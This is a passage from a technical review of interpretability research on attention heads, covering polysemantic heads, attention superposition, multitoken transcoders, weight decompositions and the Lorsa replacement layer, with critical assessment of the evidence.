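*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes heads without SAEs, using the token-to-token mappings in their weights, such as "water" to "Water", and has GPT-4o look for patterns in them. GPT-4o described a pattern in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, and in 20–60% in the early and last layers. In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. A head with one recognisable pattern may still have other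 roles, so these results also leave open whether polysemanticity is widespread.

### Two tasks for head 10.2

Kissane and colleagues directly confirmed one case of polysemanticity, in head 10.2. Its top features suggested that it performs two tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and continuing a web address with plausible characters after "pic.twitter.com/".

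They wrote artificial prompts for each task, removed the output of each layer 10 head in turn, and measured how much the prediction loss changed. Removing head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

Removing a whole head normally can't separate its tasks, but here the features had suggested which tasks to test, and each task had its own prompts. The experiment is good evidence that this head performs at least two tasks. It doesn't show whether they use separate directions within the head's 64 dimensions, and testing one head does little to confirm the estimate for the other 129 heads.

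### Long and short induction

Olsson and colleagues observed that language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, but their top features suggested that the two differ.

An ordinary induction head needs only one repeated token. The top features of head 5.1 were active where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as when A, B, C, …, A, B leads to C. For example, heads 5.1 and 5.5 both have a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. In all the strongest examples for head 5.1, several preceding tokens matched, but usually only one did for head 5.5.

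The SAE encodes only the heads' outputs, so Kissane and colleagues had to use direct feature attribution to notice this difference. They found the source token and compared the words before it with the words at the current position.

They then tested the idea without SAEs by measuring each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with short matches.

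Next they took passages with long matches from the training data and replaced a token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Two further tests were consistent with this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct prediction rose sharply with longer matches, whereas head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of training text, most cases where head 5.1 attended strongly to a token involved a long match.

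This is the best-supported result in the paper, because four different tests support it and none involves a judgement about features. It's less clear that finding it required an SAE. Olsson and colleagues had already noted that an induction head could match more than the preceding token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) had also reported long-match induction in a two-layer model, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. Both induction heads in that model did it, so the new finding is the specialisation. Anyone who suspected it could have tested for it by varying the length of the match, without training a dictionary, but apparently nobody had. The result also covers just one pair of induction heads and doesn't explain why larger models have so many more.

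### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

In indirect object identification, the task in the sentence about Mary and John ("… John gave a drink to"), GPT-2 Small very reliably predicts the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues tried 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name scored higher than the repeated one in 99.3% of them, by 3.56 logits on average. The main steps of their 26-head circuit are as follows:

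1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both write that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) attend to the second "John". They move this information into the queries of the name mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
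3. The name mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the prediction.

The S-inhibition heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a stronger positional signal, which identifies the position to avoid. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression in which the best prediction of the logit difference is 2.31 times the positional signal plus 0.99 times the token signal.

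Wang and colleagues did not establish whether the model represents the place as an absolute position in the text or as the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal as indicating whether to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause.

#### Three features in layer 5

Before looking for the signal, Kissane and colleagues checked whether their SAEs preserved the model's ability to do the task. Replacing the attention output of any one layer from 1 to 6 with its reconstruction left the logit difference about the same. In layers 0, 7 and 8, the difference dropped noticeably. In layers 9 to 11 it rose, but the model's overall predictions changed so much that the rise probably reflected damage. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so the SAEs couldn't describe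 the whole circuit, but they were good enough for the induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

Hundreds of layer 5 features were active at the second "John" in at least one prompt. Kissane and colleagues removed them one at a time and found three whose removal lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. Removing the SAE's error term had only a minor effect, so the dictionary probably missed little that mattered here.

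All three features are active on repeated words. Two respond when the earlier occurrence came before "and", and they matter for sentences that begin "When John and Mary". The third responds when the earlier occurrence came after "and", as in "When Mary and John". Similar features turned up in layers 3 and 6. This suggested that the positional signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

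Attention patterns alone would hardly have suggested this, because all three features seem to come mainly from head 5.5, which performs induction in both kinds of sentence. The usual prompts also can't distinguish the two descriptions of the signal, because the first name always comes before "and" and the second after it.

#### Testing the "and" hypothesis

The test replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with the outputs from an altered prompt. The score is the share of the logit difference that remains, scaled so that the intact model scores 100% and setting those outputs to zero scores 0%.

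In one version, Kissane and colleagues altered the prompt by changing the names and adding text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the token signal, the absolute positions and the distance, but not which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The model kept 93% of the logit difference. In the other version, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. With five other replacements for "and", it kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

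The 93% result rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal. It can't distinguish the "and" hypothesis from a simple rule about the first and second name, because the altered prompts also keep the names in order. The evidence for "and" comes from replacing the word, which does a lot of damage even though the order of the names stays the same. Some of that damage may have another cause, since "Mary including John" is an odd phrase that the model may process differently in several ways.

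Kissane and colleagues conclude too strongly that the positional signal depends only on which side of "and" a name is on. With "alongside" in place of "and", 43% of the difference remains. The token signal can hardly account for that, because removing it in the other test reduced the difference by only 7%. The model may also use the order of the names, or the features may respond weakly to words that resemble "and". The relatively high score for "plus" fits the second explanation.

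#### Inhibition that is partly promotion

Kissane and colleagues also followed the three features to the next step of the circuit. They combined the OV matrix of S-inhibition head 8.6 with the QK matrix of name mover head 9.9 and calculated how each layer 5 feature changes the attention to each feature at the second name. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts, while all terms involving SAE error explained about 15%.

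These pairs lower the attention to the repeated name when it is the second one, as expected. When it is the first, they raise the attention to the second name, which is the correct answer, so an S-inhibition head can also promote the right name. This finding has weaker support than the one about "and" because Kissane and colleagues did not test it without SAEs.

*Talking Heads* (2024) recovers part of this without SAEs, by splitting the weight matrices of heads into components that each write to a single direction. In the S-inhibition heads, scaling one such component was enough to switch a name mover's attention from one name to the other. The method needs no training and works in the layers where the SAEs reconstruct the task poorly. But it identifies the signal only as "first name or second name", while the SAE features also showed the connection with "and". Ge and colleagues independently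 found "and" features in the same task, also with SAEs.

### From narrow tasks to ordinary text

A narrow task can give a misleading picture of a head. In the Mary and John sentences, head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge against mistakes. The behaviour makes more sense given what the head does on ordinary text, where it suppresses many kinds of copying. "Mary" fits this pattern because earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text.

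Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying heads on ordinary text. They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than GPT-2 Small. It combines three kinds of evidence:

- Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, on passages from a large dataset or, in Anthropic's internal version, on sentences that the user types in.
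- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a head's queries, keys and outputs vary most. Separate clusters along these directions suggest separate behaviours.
- Feature attributions explain a single case of attention. They split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token, and do the same for what the head copies. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million entries.

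One of the heads performs a loose kind of induction on poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The attributions pair a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The matching is loose, but the head copies the line break just as an ordinary induction head would. Luger and colleagues found that such heads are more common in the middle layers, while early induction heads often copy literally. Induction heads that seem redundant can also differ in this way.

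#### A head with three behaviours

Earlier research had described an early-layer head that helps the model track the width of a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it do three things:

- It attends from one line break to a previous one, which is the known behaviour.
- It joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It joins the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776".

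The three behaviours form separate clusters in the PCA of the queries, keys and outputs, and together account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. This is strong evidence of polysemanticity, and it hardly depends on a dictionary, since the attention patterns and PCA were enough to find it.

When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The feature attributions for years had looked just as clear on individual examples, but they suggested a wider range. They paired a feature for the token "1" with one for the three digits that follow, which should cover every year from 1000 to 1999.

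#### A head that may have only one

Another head was known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Its strongest examples on ordinary text included passages where the model was about to repeat something from the context, but no multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to attend to whatever content earlier layers had marked as relevant.

The features in the attributions differed between multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. However, the head's key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. The PCA showed one continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, general role, but they looked at only a handful of examples and had no description of that role precise enough to test.

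If they are right, the survey of GPT-2 Small may overestimate polysemanticity. An annotator who saw separate features for multiple-choice answers, sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue could easily judge them unrelated even though the head treats them alike.

#### Attention to the odd one out

The last head in the study attends mostly between places and people. In a list of countries, it attends from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country outside Europe. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

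The head's weights explain the pattern. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. The head therefore suppresses attention within a group, which makes the outsider stand out.

Yet many of its examples on ordinary text don't clearly fit this description, and some are not about places at all. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. The attributions showed a Zambia feature at "a". When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as suppression within a group would predict. But it also fell with the 51 other African countries, to a median of 0.27, so the rule explains only part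 of the attention.

The word "a" carries the Zambia feature because an earlier head attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and wrote the feature at the position of "a".

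## Features spread over several heads and layers

In the passage about Zambia, two heads work in sequence, each performing a different operation. Attention superposition is the stronger claim that several heads may each perform part of a single operation, such as copying a name forward. A dictionary for one head could then contain only fragments of that operation.

### What the hypothesis claims

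*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) states the hypothesis that one elementary attention operation extends over several heads and that one head takes part in several operations. An operation moves certain information between certain pairs of tokens. Anthropic described the idea in May 2023, using the term "attentional feature" for the relationship between two such tokens and equating it with a linear combination of heads. For example, the link from a closing bracket to its opening bracket might be 0.7 times one head's attention pattern plus 0.4 times another's.

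| Situation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| One role each | copies names | attends to the previous token |
| Redundancy | copies names | copies names |
| Polysemanticity | copies names and matches brackets | attends to the previous token |
| Attention superposition | part of all three operations | another part of all three |

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, reports many heads that seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text. It counts this as some evidence for attention superposition but leaves finding a clear example to later work. The same pattern would appear if the heads were redundant copies of one operation.

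Polysemanticity is also weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation. Another is imperfect training, which may settle on a solution that works well but mixes unrelated features. If two features rarely occur together, separating them does little to reduce the training loss. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles line breaks, long words and years therefore supports only the second part of the hypothesis.

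Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter condition, using "superposition" only for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads. A layer might also spread a few computations over many heads, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a reason this could help. In its analysis of queries and keys, dividing the work among several heads reduces interference when the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are things to represent.

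### Toy models

Anthropic's first toy models were small one-layer transformers that learned skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form A … B → C, which means that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the model should predict C. The training sequences were random, except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams shared their first token, for example 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5.

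A head that attends back to 0 can't predict 4 in one case and 5 in the other. The same limit produces errors such as "keep … in bay". Conflicting rules therefore seemed to need separate heads. When a model had more such rules than heads, it encoded each rule in at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules with zero loss. Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the score of the token that would complete the rule. If token 0 is present, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0's output.

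| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | raises 4 | attends to 0, writes nothing | predicts 4 |
| 0 … 2 | raises 5 | attends to 0, writes nothing | predicts 5 |
| … 1, without a 0 | raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 | no preference |

The earlier argument overlooked that a head can attend to the current token, and that the softmax lets one token draw attention away from another. In the trained models, each head implemented some of the rules, which made the solution look more complicated than it was. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was attention superposition. By the stricter definition it probably isn't, because the rules together amount to one conditional that two heads can compute exactly.

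Independent researchers then tried a task with a fixed current token. The model reads a sequence such as "3 … 4 0", and at the final 0 it has to give an answer that depends on which two of the tokens 1 to 4 came before. A model with two heads solved this perfectly. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so together they always attended to both tokens.

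In the example, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so its attention to 3 rules out 2, and it raises only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head's attention to 4 rules out 1, and it raises only the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

These heads compute something jointly, but a single head can also solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, enough to keep the four tokens apart. The two-head model used its joint scheme even with that many dimensions, so a shortage of heads doesn't explain why it did. This makes it an example of a computation that is distributed across heads without being in superposition.

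#### Five operations in two heads

The model Anthropic described in January 2024 comes closer to the original idea. It has two heads to represent five true operations, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and OV matrix $W_i$. The patterns and matrices are random, with most entries zero. A single learned 2 × 5 matrix mixes the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. After a ReLU, the output should match that of the five original operations.

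Write $m_i$ for column $i$ of the mixing matrix, which contains the two heads' shares in operation $i$, and $X$ for the matrix with one residual vector per row. Before the ReLU, the two heads together compute

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_i m_{hi} A_i\Big) X \Big(\sum_j m_{hj} W_j^\top\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j^\top$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the true operations, at full strength if every $m_i$ has length one. All other terms are interference, where the attention pattern of operation $i$ moves the information of operation $j$. The problem is to place five vectors in a plane with as little harmful overlap as possible, as in the earlier toy model that stored five features in two dimensions. The trained mixing matrix had a geometry very similar to that model's.

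Anthropic found that this superposition depended on sparse OV matrices and tended not to appear with dense ones. Judging by the formula, this is probably because a stray term disturbs only a few output coordinates when $W_j$ is sparse, but all of them when it is dense.

The model shows that five operations can share two heads, but its task is easier than a transformer's. The model is given the attention patterns and can combine them with negative weights. A transformer head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and softmax weights are never negative.

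*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied softmax attention models trained to solve several regression tasks at once from examples in the input. With two heads per task, each pair specialised in one task. With only three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both, and one had both positive and negative weights. The shortage of heads led to sharing, as the hypothesis predicts, though the problem is far simpler than language.

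### Hints in trained models

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined the second-layer heads of a transformer that had learned to use examples in its input. On average, all the heads seemed to do the same thing, but each levelled off at about 80% of its attention on the correct token. Their patterns could differ considerably on individual sequences, and the combined effect of several heads was not the sum of their separate effects. Exact copies would not differ in this way, and the paper presents this as preliminary evidence for superposition.

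Kissane and colleagues found a feature in a language model that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. Across 10 million tokens, contributions from the word "Which" explained more than half of the variance, and more than 95% where the activation was above 2. The heads therefore seem to collect this feature together from the same word, though they might also be redundant. A dictionary for the whole layer can represent it as a single feature.

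### Multitoken transcoders

An attention output SAE codes what reaches a token, but not the route it took. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, introduced the multitoken transcoder, which learns both together. It takes the residual stream before a layer, at every position, and predicts what the attention heads of that layer add. Each feature $m$ has three parts:

1. An encoder computes the feature's strength $f_{jm}$ at every source token $j$, much as in an SAE.
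2. A head loading vector $\ell_m$ has one number for each head in the layer. It combines the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for this feature, which moves the strengths to later tokens.
3. A decoder direction $d_m$ specifies what the feature writes at the destination.

With $A^{(k)}$ as the attention pattern of head $k$, and leaving out offsets, the prediction at position $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_m \Big(\sum_j B^{(m)}_{ij} f_{jm}\Big) d_m, \qquad B^{(m)} = \sum_k \ell_{mk} A^{(k)}$$

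The transcoder has an extra attention pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so it can imitate computation that does not move information between tokens. This matters when it has to predict the whole residual stream after the layer, including the MLP's contribution.

To see what combining attention patterns can achieve, suppose head A divides its attention between a name and a comma, and head B between the comma and the first token.

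| | Name | Comma | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on the two heads attends to the name but not to the comma, although neither head does this alone. The weight of −0.5 on the first token has no effect if the feature is inactive there. If the feature has a strength of 2 at the name, it reaches the destination with a strength of 1.

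Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first break in a repetitive code pattern. Another tracked sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign at the turning point. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, though it is unclear why.

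Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and often several of them had nearly the same head loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings also seemed to share a purpose, such as predicting delimiters or tracking position in a clause.

#### How much information does one operation move?

Each transcoder feature writes in only one direction. An induction operation that copies many kinds of information would therefore appear as many features with the same loadings, while a skip-trigram would appear as only one. If attention consisted of these two types of operation, there should be many small groups of features and a few large ones.

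Jermyn and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering the head loading vectors. They instead found that the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law across a very wide range of cluster counts. They suggest that attention operations vary continuously in how many dimensions they move. An SAE trained on the values of two layers gave similar results, so the smoothness is probably not caused by looking at one layer at a time.

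#### Binding each feature to one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the feature's usual pattern. They took these results as moderate evidence for superposition.

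The result does show that features bound to one head describe a layer inefficiently. It also makes perfect redundancy an unlikely explanation, because if three heads had identical patterns, a feature bound to one of them could write three times as strongly and stand in for all three. But if the heads do roughly the same job with somewhat different patterns, the restricted transcoder may need a separate feature for each head, which alone could triple L0. The test can't distinguish such imperfect copies from a layer that packs more operations than it has heads into shared patterns.

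Training may also explain some of the gap. Choosing one head per feature is a discrete decision, which gradient descent often handles badly, so the restricted version may have ended further from its best solution. The same team had earlier tried to imitate an attention layer using a much wider layer of simple heads. They found interpretable heads but could not overcome the training difficulties.

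Both versions of the transcoder also inherit their attention patterns from the original model. They can reveal useful combinations of these patterns but not how queries and keys produce the patterns, and they cannot represent an operation whose pattern is not a linear combination of the existing ones. The numbers come from one model and an informal research note, which Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

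#### Learning what and where together

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether the information a feature carries is linked to the route it takes. They trained an SAE on its own objective, without regard to attention, and used its features as the source features of a one-head transcoder. The resulting features were substantially harder to interpret than those of an ordinary one-head transcoder, and many attended too broadly or were polysemantic. Reconstruction was somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise similar or substantially worse.

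This is a fairer comparison than the single-head test because both versions are limited to one head per feature. It suggests that an SAE on attention outputs loses something by not accounting for where the information came from. These SAEs are still easier to train because they need only one token position at a time, while a transcoder needs the whole text.

### Values in two layers

If heads in different layers share operations, even a dictionary for a whole layer is too narrow. Jermyn and colleagues trained three SAEs on value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model, the layers with the clearest induction heads. One SAE coded the values of all heads in layer 4, another those in layer 10, and the third both sets concatenated. For the same error, the joint SAE used roughly half as many active features as the other two combined. They saw this as significant evidence that attention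 representations extend across layers.

The size of the gap depends on how the separate SAEs are combined. Jermyn and colleagues added the L0s, but for the normalised errors they divided the sum by $\sqrt2$. If the errors are normalised by variance, as is usual, and both layers have equal variance, the errors should be averaged. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 would then overstate the separate SAEs' combined error by about 41%, so some of the gap could come from how the errors were combined.

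A larger problem is that the values in layers 4 and 10 can contain the same features. A head's value at a token is a linear function of the residual stream there, before the head's attention is applied, and the stream carries many features forward from layer 4 to layer 10. A feature that heads in both layers read counts twice toward L0 with two separate SAEs but only once with a joint SAE. If both layers read exactly the same features, joint training would halve L0 even if their heads attended to different tokens and used the features for unrelated purposes.

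The experiment therefore supports shared content across layers, but provides little evidence about shared operations. Cross-layer SAEs on attention outputs are more relevant to operations, because outputs depend on where the heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues found that one such design had a slightly better trade-off between error and L0 than separate output SAEs, which also suggests some sharing across layers.

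### What successor heads have in common

Researchers use transcoders and SAEs to look for shared operations in a model's activations. In a September 2024 update, Anthropic looked for them in the weights of heads, starting from successor heads in an 18-layer model. For every head, the researchers calculated how strongly its OV circuit maps each ordered token, such as "2" or "Wednesday", to every other one. They wrote each head's results as a single row and stacked the rows.

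They then applied independent component analysis, which splits data into components whose weights are as statistically independent as possible. Each component is a kind of "meta-head", and each real head is a weighted sum of meta-heads. The researchers chose this method because they expected the weights to be fairly independent, with most close to zero and a few large. They considered dictionary learning a plausible alternative, but it would allow only positive weights, so copying a token and suppressing it would need separate components. With independent component analysis, the two can share a component with opposite signs.

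One component mapped tokens to their successors and, to some extent, to successors in related sequences, so "1" led to "2" but also to "two" and "second". Another copied tokens, mapping "Monday" to "Monday" and "Mon". A few represented only the category, and one of these mapped English number words and numerals to a nearly even mixture of numbers. The best successor head favoured the correct successor for about 80% of the ordered tokens, and the second best for about 60%. The second head's errors mostly stayed within similar categories, as one would expect from a head that combines succession with category.

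The three heads with the largest weights on the succession component were in layers 10, 11 and 13. The researchers measured each head's importance by replacing its output with its average and recording how much the correct successor's score changed. The three heads ranked first, third and fifth among all heads. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5 and had small weights on the component. They may help indirectly, for instance by affecting where later successor heads attend. A faster estimate based on gradients ranked the same head first but otherwise matched the other methods poorly.

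The components fit both parts of the hypothesis, since several heads share the succession component and combine it with others. But three heads with the same component could again be three imperfect copies. The analysis also covered only ordered tokens and the OV circuit, so it doesn't show whether the heads attend to the same places. Its main contribution is to show that a head can be a mixture of simpler parts that recur in other heads, which a dictionary for one head could not reveal.

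### Decomposing the weights of a whole layer

Bushnaq and colleagues also decompose weights, but they include the queries and keys, so they don't have to take the attention patterns as given. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$. The query matrices of all heads in a layer form a single matrix, so $u_c$ has one slice per head, like a feature direction in an attention output SAE. One subcomponent can therefore contribute to the queries of every head in the layer, and the same applies to keys.

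A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the prediction on each token. Training encourages it to mark few subcomponents as important. The model's output must also stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are fully or partly removed, whether in random combinations or in those chosen to do the most damage. This is meant to keep the method from inventing narrow subcomponents that work on a few texts but play no role in the model.

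#### Attention to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. In layer 1, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. They consider this weak evidence by itself because subcomponents can span all heads by default, and a small weight in a head may not matter.

Head 1 in layer 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly over short distances, both in head 1 and in other heads. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference to the average attention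 pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this is one computation distributed across heads. The experiment supports a common input direction, but it can't show whether the heads depend on one another, because removing the subcomponent changes all six at once. The training objective also favours merging, because one subcomponent that serves six heads counts once, while six separate ones would count six times.

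The OV circuits suggest that the heads are not just copies of one another. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. Most overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less. The subspaces that the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. These differences are small, but they are consistent with several heads attending to the previous token because together they can copy more information than one head could.

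#### Other behaviours in the same layer

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others. Head 1 therefore takes part in at least two operations, each involving several heads, which matches both parts of the hypothesis.

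Spreading operations over several heads need not be superposition in the stricter sense, however. Layer 1 had only 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, while its queries and keys have 768 dimensions each, so all of these directions could be at right angles. The layer may distribute its operations because that is useful or because training happened to find such a solution.

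A more specific behaviour was concentrated in fewer heads. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with key subcomponents for "it", "there" and "here", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is". This interaction occurs mainly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. A dictionary for head 3 might therefore describe this behaviour fairly well, whereas a dictionary for any single head would miss part of how the model attends to the previous token.

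The decomposition is approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed or weakened supposedly unimportant subcomponents, without choosing them to cause the most damage, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02. The original model had reached those two losses after 27% and 8% of its training, respectively. With a long enough search, they also found combinations of these subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically. This problem casts less doubt on the evidence about previous-token attention, because the removal there had a large and specific effect, but that evidence comes from one small model.

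#### A more direct test

To test for polysemanticity, Luger and colleagues propose splitting a head into several new heads, each with one behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original. Testing for superposition would require doing this for a whole layer and showing that reproducing it takes more single-behaviour heads than the layer originally had. The new heads would also have to form their own attention patterns, which multitoken transcoders can't do. Lorsa comes close to this design. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that about 25% of Lorsa's learned units extend over several of the original heads.

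## Replacing the attention layer with sparse one-dimensional heads

A replacement layer computes its own attention patterns, whereas a multitoken transcoder inherits them from the original heads. The replacement layer reads the same residual stream as the original layer, computes new queries, keys and values, and learns to predict the original layer's output. If it consists of many simple heads, each may perform a single operation, and a researcher can then study both where that head attends and what it copies.

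### Two early attempts

The gated attention block, from 2023, is a layer trained to reproduce the outputs of a toy model's attention layer. The toy models were small one-layer transformers trained on skip-trigrams with a shared first token, such as 0 … 1 → 6 and 0 … 2 → 7. The replacement layer has twice as many heads as the original, and each head has an extra pair of small query and key matrices. The dot product of the resulting queries and keys gives a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of tokens, and the head multiplies its attention weight by this gate.

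A penalty on the gates discourages several heads from attending between the same two tokens. It uses an L0.6 norm, which is about 1.6 for two half-open gates and 1 for one fully open gate, so using a single head gives a lower penalty.

In the main experiment, a model with four heads had learned five rules. Four of the rules each relied on one head, and the model still completed them correctly when the researchers removed the other three heads. The fifth rule needed all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each rule relied on a single head. The method also worked on several other toy models, none of them a language model. It's unclear how much superposition there was to remove, since Anthropic had found that two heads can implement many such rules exactly.

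Anthropic's attention replacement layer was meant for real language models. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many heads to imitate an existing one and penalised each head for complex QK and OV circuits. They settled on the penalty

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\ \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the two circuits as single matrices. The double bars with a star stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices of low rank.

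Within the limits on $\beta$, the penalty favors splitting unrelated operations into separate heads but keeping an operation like induction in one head. Suppose $\beta$ is 3/4 and every independent direction adds 1 to a circuit's norm. Two skip-trigrams have a penalty of $(2 \times 2)^{3/4}$, or about 2.8, in one head, but only 2 in separate heads. An induction head that matches on two directions and copies two others also has a penalty of about 2.8. Splitting it into the simplest possible heads would take four, because each matching direction must be paired with each copied direction, and would raise the penalty to 4.

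The layer contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mainly blamed the training. Running many heads efficiently was hard, the loss had many settings, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They still thought the approach could probably work, but they moved on to narrower experiments such as the multitoken transcoder.

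### How Lorsa works

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, avoids the complexity penalty by making every head simple from the start. Zhengfu He, Junxuan Wang and colleagues presented it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, as a preprint in April 2025 and at ICLR in 2026.

An ordinary head in GPT-2 Small moves 64 numbers from one token to another. A Lorsa head moves one number and writes in one direction. Its computation has four steps:

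1. At each token $j$, take the dot product of the residual vector $x_j$ with the head's value vector $w_m$. The result is a single number.
2. Average these numbers with the head's attention weights. This gives the activation $z_{im}$ of head $m$ at the current position $i$.
3. Keep the $K$ heads with the largest activations at that position and set all others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining activation by the head's output direction $o_m$ and add up the results.

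As formulas, leaving out offsets:

$$z_{im} = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(m)}_{ij}\,(w_m \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_{im}\, o_m$$

Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat y_i$ and the original layer's output, with no sparsity penalty.

The second formula is that of a TopK SAE, with the output directions as the dictionary and the activations as the code. The difference is in the encoder. An SAE computes its code from the vector it reconstructs, while Lorsa computes it from the residual stream at the current and earlier tokens.

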